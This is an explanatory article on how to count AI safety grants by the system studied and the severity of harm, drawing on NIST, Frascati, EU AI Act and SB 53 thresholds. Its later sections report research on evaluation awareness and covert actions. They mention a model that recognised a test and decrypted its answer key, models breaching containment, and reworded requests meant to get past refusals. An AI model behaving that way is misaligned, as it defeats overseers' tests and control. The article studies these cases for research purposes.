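# Classifying AI Safety Grants by the System Studied Rather Than by Topic

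## What a count of AI safety grants measures

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Governments and charitable foundations fund much of it through grants, and many publish a short record of each grant. Analysts add up the grants in these records to estimate how much money goes to AI safety and whether the amount is growing. Because there is no agreed boundary between AI safety and other AI research, the total depends heavily on how an analyst decides which grants to include.

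Suppose a science agency makes two awards in the same month, each worth $500,000 over three years and each with the word "robustness" in its title. An award here means one grant by one funder. The first goes to a university group building an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to spot rust on wheat leaves. The group wants the classifier to stay accurate when the light changes, when the farmer has a cheap phone, and when the wheat is a variety absent from the training pictures. The second goes to a group studying a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that can answer questions and write prose or code. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions on making a nerve agent. The group wants to know whether the model still refuses after a user rewords the request, translates it into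 a rare language, or spreads it over twenty harmless-looking messages.

An analyst who uses the topic criterion, which classifies awards by subject or keywords, counts two safety awards totaling $1 million. An analyst who uses the object-of-study criterion, which considers the systems an award concerns and the harm it addresses, counts one award worth $500,000. The lower figure measures how much money goes to preventing severe harm from AI systems that could plausibly cause it. It does not measure the value of the wheat project, which may well do more good per dollar. The full test addresses how severe and how plausible the harm must be.

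### Who counts, and from what

The public record of an award usually holds a title, an amount, start and end dates, the recipient and an abstract of a few paragraphs. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, has a public search page for its awards. Full proposals, with their experimental plans, mostly stay private, so outsiders often have only the abstract to go on. Funders count awards to account for their budgets. Think tanks count them to argue that a government spends too little on safety or funds the wrong things, and science policy researchers count them to follow a field over time. A count may end up in a budget request or a comparison between countries without the rule that produced it. No official body appears to have published a grant count made with exactly the object-of-study criterion.

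Most of the difficulty comes from four topics. Robustness research tries to make a system perform well under conditions that differ from its training conditions, including ones an attacker has chosen. Fairness research tries to find and reduce harmful bias in a system's decisions, such as when a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Explainability research develops ways to describe how a system reached an output, so that a doctor or a loan applicant can understand it. Privacy-preserving learning trains models without exposing the people whose records are in the data, for example by adding statistical noise or leaving the records on each hospital's own computers.

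All four have a place in an influential American list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, set out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in a chapter of its risk-management framework, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
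- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST puts robustness under "valid and reliable", the category it treats as the base for all the others, rather than giving it a separate entry. It also connects robustness to resilience.

Only one of the seven headings is called "safe". NIST takes its definition from an international standard, which says that under defined conditions a system should not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. NIST gives the most urgent priority to risks of death or serious injury. Counting only this heading as safety research doesn't work either. NIST advises developers to take cues from safety practice in transport and healthcare, so a warehouse robot that might crush a foot fits under "safe". Theft of a model, or an attacker's tampering with its training data, goes under "secure and resilient", though the theft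 of a highly capable model could matter far more than an injury from the robot.

The list is this general because NIST wrote it for a different purpose. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size, which NIST describes as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Its definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, so the wheat classifier and the language model both qualify. That breadth suits a manager who has to consider the risks of whatever product the company runs. It gives an analyst of safety spending almost no help, because the list was written to apply to every system equally.

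### Labels can move while the research stays put

A count by keyword also depends on funders' vocabulary, which recently changed in the United States. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, to the extent the law permits. They need not alter earlier grants. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, "SI" covers the existing statutory definition of AI, and agencies will probably use the new term in their solicitations, the documents that invite researchers to apply.

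NSF has already switched to the new name. Its page *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of "SI research", and NSF has announced funding opportunities for a "Presidential SI Challenge". Anyone who searches award abstracts from 2020 to 2027 for "artificial intelligence" may therefore see an apparent collapse in awards in late 2026, because old awards use the old name, new ones use the new name, and some applicants use either. Adding "SI" to the search would also return physics abstracts that mention SI units and chemistry abstracts that use "Si" for silicon.

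Use of the word "safety" is no more stable. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which the Biden administration set up with about 200 industry partners, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The executive order is a clearer example, because the consortium's goals changed along with its name: NIST now wants it to work on innovation and adoption. But NIST also said that the group would continue some of its previous work, and six task groups will deal with measurement and evaluation. An analyst who went by the name would record the end of a safety programme that, judging by the task groups' work, may have only partly ended.

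Even the framework's list of trustworthy characteristics is under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A count that takes its definitions from the framework could therefore change with the next edition, even if no laboratory changes its plans.

### Technique, system, purpose and harm

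People disagree over counts partly because a label can refer to any of four features of an award. The technique is the method the researchers develop or use. The system is the AI they work on, or the AI they hope the work will apply to. The purpose is what the funder or the team wants to achieve, and the harm is the bad outcome that success would make less likely. The wheat and refusal awards appear again below, with a third invented award.

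| Invented award | Technique | System | Purpose | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat rust | Training on altered photographs | Image classifier for leaves | Earlier treatment of crops | Lost harvests |
| Refusals | Attack prompts, then retraining against them | Large language model open to the public | A model that declines dangerous requests | Chemical attack with many deaths |
| Error bounds | Mathematical proofs about worst-case errors | Small image classifier now, language models later | Guarantees that developers can rely on | Depends on the later system |

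"Robustness", "explainability" and "privacy-preserving" more or less belong in the first column. "Fairness" is closer to the last column because it implies a harm (discrimination), though most analysts of severe harm would place a typical case below their threshold. Adding the four topics together therefore combines methods with harms.

A project's purpose also doesn't always match the harm it helps prevent. A software company might fund the refusals project because embarrassing outputs drive away customers. The purpose would then be commercial, but the work would still help prevent the same harm. The opposite happens when an applicant ends an abstract on routine image recognition with a sentence about catastrophic risk. The object-of-study criterion uses the system and harm columns and requires a plausible connection between them, so such a sentence isn't enough on its own.

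### Field and objective in official statistics

For decades, government statisticians have separated what research is about from what it is for. The *Frascati Manual 2015* sets out the internationally recognised method for collecting statistics on research and development (R&D). It is published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and contains two classifications that a compiler can apply to the same project.

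The OECD's *Classification and distribution by Fields of Research and Development (FORD)* puts two projects in the same field if their content is sufficiently similar. It judges similarity by the knowledge the projects draw on, the phenomena or problems they study, the methods and professional backgrounds of the researchers, and the areas of application. Its fields include mechanical engineering and veterinary science. The UN Statistics Division's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)* entry lists the scheme as operational.

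The other classification sorts by aim. The OECD's chapter on budgets, *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), lists fourteen socio-economic objectives, including health, energy, agriculture, defence and the general advancement of knowledge. The OECD illustrates the difference with a project to develop fuel cells for military use in remote, hostile places, which a defence ministry pays for in full. The project's content draws on engineering and relates to energy, but its primary objective is defence. The OECD considers the primary objective more fundamental than the content for documenting government policy, and recommends classifying budget data by objective. It also recommends collecting data on objectives from funders, because the people who perform the research are the least likely to supply it.

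The two schemes separate the invented awards, at least partly. By field, both could be classified as computer science, although the wheat project could also count as agricultural science, which the OECD defines by application. By objective, the wheat project belongs under agriculture. The refusals project probably belongs under the general advancement of knowledge if a science agency pays for it, but the same experiments would be classified under defence if a defence ministry paid. The Frascati approach is a respectable precedent for recording content and aim separately, but none of its fourteen objectives is AI safety, or the prevention of accidents from technology generally.

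The OECD's classification uses the funder's objective, which a compiler may have to assign to a whole appropriation when no finer detail exists. Classifying by object of study requires a judgement on each award, which is much more work than reading a budget line. Judging individual awards is still consistent with the manual, since the OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015) describes an R&D project as a set of activities with a specific purpose, its own objectives and expected outcomes.

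Two of the manual's practices apply directly to counts of AI safety grants. The first is for projects with several aims, such as the OECD's example of an aircraft project that a government funds mainly for military reasons but also to help exports and civil aviation. A country may record every aim, but it reports the project to international organisations only under the primary one, so the same money doesn't appear in several totals. The same problem arises when a safety award concerns both fairness and dangerous capabilities. The second practice is for budget items that are only partly R&D. Compilers may estimate the R&D share with a coefficient, and should make their coefficients as open as possible so that others can review them. Similarly, if one of five projects at a $10 million research centre studies language models, an analyst could count $2 million and publish the fraction.

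### Test systems, target systems and errors in the count

Classifying the error-bounds award in the table requires two more terms. A test system is the AI system on which a project runs its experiments, and a target system is the one to which the researchers mean their results to apply. In the wheat project, they are the same system. The error-bounds team works on a small image classifier, because proofs about worst-case behaviour take a great deal of computation as models grow, and hopes to extend the method to language models. An analyst who classifies grants by test system leaves this award out of the count, while one who classifies them by target system may include it. The abstract may name only one of the two systems, or describe the target in a phrase too vague to identify a type of system, such as "modern AI systems".

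People and software will apply any classification rule imperfectly, and precision and recall measure how imperfectly. Suppose an agency made 1,000 AI awards in a year and careful readers agree that 40 of them meet the object-of-study criterion. An analyst searches the abstracts for "robustness" and gets 100 hits, of which 30 are among the 40. Precision is the share of flagged awards that meet the criterion, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of awards meeting the criterion that the search flagged, here 30 out of 40, or 75%.

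The search returns 100 awards, 2.5 times the correct total of 40. This ratio always equals recall divided by precision (0.75 ÷ 0.30), because both measures have the number of correct hits, here 30, as their numerator. A total can therefore be right by accident. If a search flags 40 awards and only 20 are correct, its precision and recall are both 50%, and its total is exactly right even though half the list is wrong. These errors would matter to an official who wants to invite the grant holders to a workshop, but perhaps not to a minister who wants only the total.

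Because awards differ in size, a search can overstate total funding by a different percentage than it overstates the number of awards. If the 30 correct hits and the 10 awards that the search missed average $1 million each, and the 70 wrong hits average $400,000, the search finds $58 million when the true total is $40 million. That overstates the dollars by 45%, compared with 150% for the number of awards. Analysts who report both figures let readers see this difference.

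When an analyst defines a topic by keyword, precision is the same as the pass rate, the share of the topic's awards that also meet the object-of-study criterion. With a pass rate of 30%, the analyst can cut 100 robustness awards to 30. Correcting the robustness total cannot recover the 10 missed awards, because they were never in it. One of them might test whether a language model can help a novice make a pathogen, in an abstract that never uses the word "robustness".

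## The criterion written as a test for one award

Two readers can apply the object-of-study criterion to the same abstract and reach opposite answers, because "plausible" and "severe" leave each of them a lot of room. A written procedure narrows that room. The annotator, the person who reads the abstracts and classifies them, answers six questions about each award:

1. What is the test system, the one the researchers will experiment on?
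2. What is the target system, the one they mean the results to apply to?
3. Is either system general-purpose, and is either frontier-scale?
4. Through what chain of events could the target system's behaviour or misuse cause harm, and would the project make that chain less likely?
5. How large would the harm be if the chain ran to its end?
6. How confident is the annotator in each answer, and which words in the abstract support it?

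Recording all six answers, instead of a single yes or no, lets a later analyst recount under a different threshold without rereading a thousand abstracts.

In the invented refusals award, the test system is a large language model open to the public, and the target is any such model whose developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. Both are general-purpose. Whether they are frontier-scale depends on which model the team tests, which the abstract may not name. In the chain, a user disguises a request, the model answers it, and an attacker makes and releases a nerve agent, which could kill hundreds of people. The annotator can be sure about the systems but should be less sure about the chain, because the attacker would still need chemicals, equipment and skill.

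The second half of question 4 is needed because research can also make harm easier to cause. A grant to make a language model better at planning chemical syntheses concerns a capable system and a route to many deaths, but it isn't safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, draws the same line by including work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". It also leaves out AI policy research, which the six questions don't, so a law professor's award on liability for frontier models could pass. An analyst who wants only technical research has to add that restriction and state it.

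### Finding the two systems

Song and colleagues distinguish an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. The distinction matters for a project that builds a small classifier to block questions about bioweapons before they reach a language model. The project's target is general-purpose, because the classifier is useful only as part of a larger system around the language model. An annotator who looks only at the classifier will mistakenly record a narrow system.

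The word "agent" needs similar care. The European Commission says in its guidance on the EU's AI Act that agents are not a separate legal category, and that an AI agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model. The Commission says only "typically" because people use the term for different kinds of software. In older abstracts on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, an "agent" is often a simulated robot or a player of simple video games. The annotator should ignore the word and look for the model inside the agent.

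Target systems are harder to classify, because anyone can claim one. The invented error-bounds team claims language models as its target. A workable rule is to accept the claimed target if the abstract names a type of system and gives some reason to expect the method to carry over to it, such as a plan to test the method on larger models or a proof that doesn't depend on the model's size. Otherwise the annotator records the target as unknown.

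### General-purpose in the official texts

The most detailed legal definition of a general-purpose AI model is in Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, which Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces in *General-purpose AI models*. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream systems or applications. The EU amended Article 3 in July 2026 but left the wording on general-purpose models unchanged.

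The EU definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An annotator who borrows the definition to count research grants should drop this exception, which makes sense in a law about products but would remove a language model that a university trains for its own experiments.

Applying the phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" still requires judgement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to make this easier with what PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports as an "indicative criterion". A model meets it if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton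 Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) equates this with a model that has one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and was trained on a large amount of data.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. A model with a billion parameters trained with 10^23 operations would therefore read roughly 17 trillion tokens, which is 10^23 divided by 6 × 10^9.

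The criterion can misclassify models in both directions, as the law firm Freshfields notes. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech or sharpens images, while a model below it may still qualify if it can do many things well. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, and the final text changed it by a factor of ten.

Abstracts almost never state training compute, so it is less useful to an annotator than the other half of the criterion, the ability to generate language. Most abstracts reveal whether the system writes text. According to Freshfields, the Commission treats generating text or speech as a strong sign of general-purpose capability. The exceptions are systems that produce language for one narrow purpose, such as a program that turns weather data into a fixed style of forecast.

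Research bodies draw the boundary more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to an official scientific summary of the field, and 33 governments backed its first edition. Its 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report's definition of general-purpose AI as systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore perform a variety of tasks. Song and colleagues, who follow the report's 2025 edition, also include systems that people can *adapt* to a wide range of tasks, which could bring in a model that does nothing useful until someone trains it further.

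Ziosi and colleagues also use "frontier" and "general-purpose" interchangeably. An annotator who adopted their usage would count a small language model running on a laptop as frontier AI, so question 3 separates the two properties.

### Frontier-scale in the official texts

European and Californian lawmakers both used training compute to identify the most capable models, but they set different thresholds. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, whose text appears in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. The Commission can also decide to put a model in that class, whatever its training compute. The July 2026 amendments did not change this article.

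California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be in the EU's top class but outside California's.

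Many university teams fine-tune an existing model, for example on hospital notes. Anyone counting grants has to decide whether the result is a new, smaller system or still the original one. The Commission's guidelines address the related question of when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own legal duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't know or estimate that figure and the original is in the EU's top class, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

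Few academic grants could pay for that much computation. A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 2.3 million hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $4.6 million, about nine times as much as one of the invented $500,000 awards. An annotator can therefore safely treat almost every fine-tuned model in a grant abstract as the same model it was fine-tuned from.

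### How large a harm is severe

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*), but it gives no figure for severity. Ziosi and colleagues draw on an international safety standard with nearly the same definition, limited to harm to people. Both definitions are reasonable for managing risk, but an annotator who multiplies a guessed probability by a guessed death toll gets a number nobody can check. The test therefore covers plausibility in question 4 and size in question 5, which keeps the two guesses separate.

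SB 53 does have figures. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
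- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

These figures are easy to borrow, but the words "single incident" affect which awards count. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 200,000 qualified people over five years and costs each of them $10,000 in wages. The loss is $2 billion, yet no single incident comes near the threshold. Deleting those two words would bring in some fairness research, so the published rule should make clear whether the analyst kept them. SB 53 also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, which is a useful check on awards that study whether chatbots repeat textbook chemistry.

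The EU's list of dangers overlaps with California's but differs mainly in including manipulation. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that the panel of experts that advises on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models met in November 2026 and discussed cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons of the kinds on California's list, and loss of control. A project on chatbots that mislead voters has a recognised path to harm on the European list, but has one on the Californian list only if the manipulation is part of a listed crime such as extortion.

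Lists like these help an annotator judge plausibility by checking whether a project's chain belongs to a category that officials already take seriously. The annotator can also check whether part of the chain has already happened. The same panel contributed questions to the EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models breached containment. A proposal to detect such breaches therefore starts from documented events, although the later links, from a breach to many deaths, remain conjecture.

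### "And" or "or"

The answers to the six questions determine whether the test or target system is general-purpose and whether the project addresses a plausible path to severe harm. These two conditions sort awards into four cells. All four examples here are invented.

| | Path to severe harm | No path to severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose system** | Does a public language model give nerve-agent instructions when a user rewords the request? | Does a language model mark school essays lower when pupils write in a regional dialect? |
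| **Narrow system** | Can engineers prove that an aircraft's collision-avoidance program never steers two planes together? | Does a wheat-rust classifier stay accurate on photographs from cheap phones? |

If an award must meet both conditions, only the nerve-agent project counts. If either is enough, the essay and aircraft projects count too, and only the wheat project is excluded. The object-of-study criterion is usually stated as requiring both conditions. This excludes some work that many people worried about catastrophe would want to keep, such as safeguards for a specialised program that designs proteins and could help someone design a toxin. Accepting either condition would include much of the engineering behind aircraft, reactors and medical devices, along with every study of language models in schools, offices and courts.

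Whether the criterion uses "and" or "or", the path to harm has to run through the system studied. For example, a project might use a large language model to summarise reports of near-misses at airports. An annotator who ticks the two boxes separately will count it under "and", because it studies a general-purpose system and may help prevent a crash. But the project should fail the path condition, because the language model is a tool here and not the source of the danger.

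The choice also changes how much mistakes matter. Suppose an agency has 100 awards, with 8 in the nerve-agent cell, 12 in the essay cell, 5 in the aircraft cell and 75 in the wheat cell. The correct total is 8 under "and" and 25 under "or". Now suppose the annotator gets each condition wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other:

| Cell | Awards | Expected to count under "and" | Expected to count under "or" |
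|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 8 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| System only | 12 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Path only | 5 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Neither | 75 | 0.8 | 14.3 |
| Total | 100 | 8.8 | 37.6 |

The "and" total is close to the true one, though about a quarter of the awards in it don't belong there. The "or" total is 50% too high, mostly because many awards meet neither condition, and an error on either one is enough to include them. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one vague abstract can hide both the system and the harm, but the "or" total will still be further off wherever most awards meet neither condition.

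### Thresholds and the passage of time

Requiring a frontier-scale system also complicates a count that covers several years, because the training compute of frontier systems grows over time. OpenAI reported 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 in its 2020 paper. It has never published the figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs, estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26, some 24 times as much as for GPT-4. Only Grok 4 is above California's threshold, while both GPT-4 and Grok 4 are above the EU's. GPT-3 is below both, although it is above the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

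Suppose an agency makes 20 awards a year, each to a team studying the most capable model it can get. With a fixed line at 10^25, the agency would have made no frontier awards in 2021 and 20 in 2025. That would look like a surge of interest in frontier safety, even though the agency's grant-making stayed the same and the count rose only because the models grew past the line.

A fixed line for "frontier-scale" also stops identifying the frontier once dozens of ordinary products cross it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 line in the following months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above the lower line for general-purpose models by July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure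 if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The alternative, a relative rule, would fairly record the imaginary agency's steady habits but would classify the same model differently at different times. Such a rule could count a system as frontier-scale if its training compute was within a factor of ten of the largest known run on the award date. The agency would then score 20 in both years. When GPT-4 came out, Epoch's estimate put it at the top, so the cut-off was about 2 × 10^24 and GPT-4 passed easily. After Grok 4, the cut-off was 5 × 10^25 and GPT-4 failed. If a team won an award in 2023 to test GPT-4's refusals and another in late 2025 to repeat the tests, only the first award would count, even though GPT-4 was no less able to help a poisoner.

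The relative rule measures attention to the most advanced systems, while the fixed rule measures attention to systems above a certain size. The AI Act uses both. Its definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, covering those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the presumption that triggers it is set at a fixed 10^25. The Commission can amend that number, and a review of the threshold was among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If a coding manual uses "above the EU threshold" instead of "10^25", the rule could change halfway through a series of counts.

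Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model. The award date does not determine which system a project studies, because a three-year project that starts in 2023 may run its last experiments on a model from 2026.

The most practical choice is to make "general-purpose" the system condition and to record scale without using it to decide the count. Whether a system writes text and handles many tasks does not change as larger models appear. A weak text generator from 2019 also meets this condition, but it should fail on the path to harm because it could not have helped anyone do much damage. The annotator should also record the model's name, the award date and any published compute estimate. An analyst can then publish a fixed series and a relative series from the same readings, and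 readers can see how far the trend depends on the choice between them.

### When the abstract does not settle the question

Some abstracts won't show whether an award meets both conditions, but one clear answer is often enough to classify it. If the criterion joins the conditions with "and", a definite "no" on either excludes the award, so a grant for a narrow crop classifier can be excluded without working out the path to harm. If it joins them with "or", a definite "yes" on either is enough to include the award. The test also needs a rule for the remaining awards, which could be to exclude them, include them, or put them in a separate "cannot tell" class.

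Suppose an agency makes 100 awards of $500,000 each, of which 8 clearly pass, 72 clearly fail and 20 have too little information to classify. AI safety funding totals $4 million without the unclear awards and $14 million with them. An advocate who believes the government neglects AI safety may be tempted to exclude them, and an official defending the budget may be tempted to include them.

Excluding unclear awards also disadvantages some kinds of research, especially theoretical work, because a team proving a general theorem has little reason to name a product. It also disadvantages older work, from before language models were common enough for applicants to mention them. Including unclear awards favours applicants who write vague abstracts.

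Both rules can show a trend even when an agency's spending on safety hasn't changed. Suppose the agency makes 240 AI awards in 2021 and 240 in 2026, and 40 meet the criterion each year. Half the abstracts are too vague to judge in 2021, but only a tenth are in 2026. Under the exclusion rule, the count rises from 20 to 36, an increase of 80%. Under the inclusion rule, it falls from 140 to 60, because the vague abstracts in 2021 include 100 awards that have nothing to do with severe harm.

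With a "cannot tell" class, the analyst reports 20 clear passes and 120 unclear awards for 2021, and 36 clear passes and 24 unclear awards for 2026. The true number of passes is therefore between 20 and 140 in 2021 and between 36 and 60 in 2026. These ranges overlap, so the analyst can't claim growth or decline. A reader who wants one number may still take the lower figure for each year.

The analyst can narrow the range by drawing a random sample of the unclear awards and reading the papers those teams later published. If 3 of 20 sampled awards from 2021 meet the criterion, the best estimate is 15% of the 120 unclear awards, or 18, for a total of 38. A standard 95% interval for the share runs from about 5% to 36%, which puts the total between roughly 26 and 63, still a much narrower range than 20 to 140. The analyst would have to wait to do this for the 2026 awards, since most of the papers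 don't exist yet.

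## The case for and against sorting by system and harm

Several researchers think that the system a project studies and the size of the harm it addresses are poor guides to whether the research makes AI safer. If they are right, an annotator could answer all six questions correctly and still produce a misleading count. Supporters of the criterion begin their argument with how AI systems fail.

### Failures that small systems don't have

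Their argument runs:

1. Some failures that could lead to severe harm occur only in capable general-purpose systems.
2. Researchers can't find or fix a failure by studying systems that don't have it.
3. A count of research on preventing these failures should therefore leave out projects that concern only other systems.

In the Bletchley Declaration, issued after the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, which is close to the first premise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the declaration to explain the scope of the second *International AI Safety Report*, which leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all covered in the 2025 edition. That scope is the closest official precedent for sorting by system and harm, though it determined which scientific evidence to review, not which grants to count.

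One such failure is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that someone is testing it and may behave differently as a result. In September 2025 a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts that the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested far more often after reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no training against covert behaviour. The OpenAI and Apollo team also found that reasoning about a test caused the model to take fewer covert actions, so part of the improvement they measured may have come from the model spotting the test.

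A model like this can reason about who is watching, which an image classifier for leaves can't do, so it could pass a check for willingness to sabotage a company's computers and then behave differently at work. The problem already affects testing. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one frontier model's aims matched its developer's, because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results to be reliable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a similar gap in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which voiced awareness of alignment tests much more often during those tests than in ordinary use. Simulations of real use brought three measures of evaluation awareness to within 2.6 times their levels in production.

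However, the word "only" in the first premise is too strong if "capable" means frontier-scale. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to 0.5. The best model, with 14 billion, scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819.

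Size mattered less than training. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while ten times as many parameters raised them by only about 0.07. Some of the models' apparent skill came from recognizing formatting. When Nayan and colleagues separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622 and several strong models fell to about chance.

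*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) gives model size a bigger role, fitting a power law that relates evaluation awareness to size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) objects that most model families in that sample contributed only one or two sizes.

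A university can therefore study whether models recognise tests using models it can afford to run, but acting on that recognition may take much more ability. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, after ordinary web searches failed, worked out that it was taking a test, identified which one, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded twice in 1,266 problems and tried another 16 times. Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes the behaviour of open models. The argument thus supports a condition on generality better than one on scale, and it doesn't yet rule out learning something useful from small models.

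### What a keyword class contains

The other argument for the criterion is that awards in the same keyword class differ widely in how much they bear on severe harm. The class total is therefore a poor measure of spending on severe harm, and an analyst who wants that figure has to sort by something else.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from two people who want a *broader* definition of safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of academic papers on 1 November 2023 for an AI term together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations to and from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, that stated no clear need for safe AI, or that applied only to one narrow domain. They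 sorted the remaining 383 papers, about one in seven, by the risk addressed.

| Risk | Papers | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | Classifiers that tolerate mislabelled training data |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Explaining what an image classifier responds to |
| System misspecification | 66 | Removing someone's data from a trained model |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | Training language models on human feedback |
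| Unsafe exploration | 54 | Agents that avoid dangerous actions while learning |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | Resisting inputs altered to fool a model |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | Carrying a classifier over to a new kind of data |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | Agents that let people correct or stop them |

The counts add up to 475 because some papers address more than one risk, so the largest group accounts for 23% of the classifications but 29% of the papers. Work on mislabelled data is more than five times as common as work on undesirable behaviour, a group that includes theoretical arguments about superintelligent AI. These papers had passed two rounds of human screening, which a keyword search of grant abstracts wouldn't include.

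Even a specific technique can serve different ends. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that AI ethics researchers use autoencoders, a type of neural network, to study bias, while safety researchers use them to find the concepts inside a model. Ethics researchers also want explanations mostly so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them so that they can stop it from failing.

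In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini accept that techniques aren't tied to particular harms but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. If robustness and interpretability methods work much the same whatever the harm, they argue, it is arbitrary to count only work on preventing catastrophe as AI safety.

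They are right about the common cause. But a grant pays for particular experiments, and a filter that removes hate speech may do nothing about bomb instructions, which nobody will know without testing it. How much this matters depends on how often results carry over from one harm to another.

### Methods that start small

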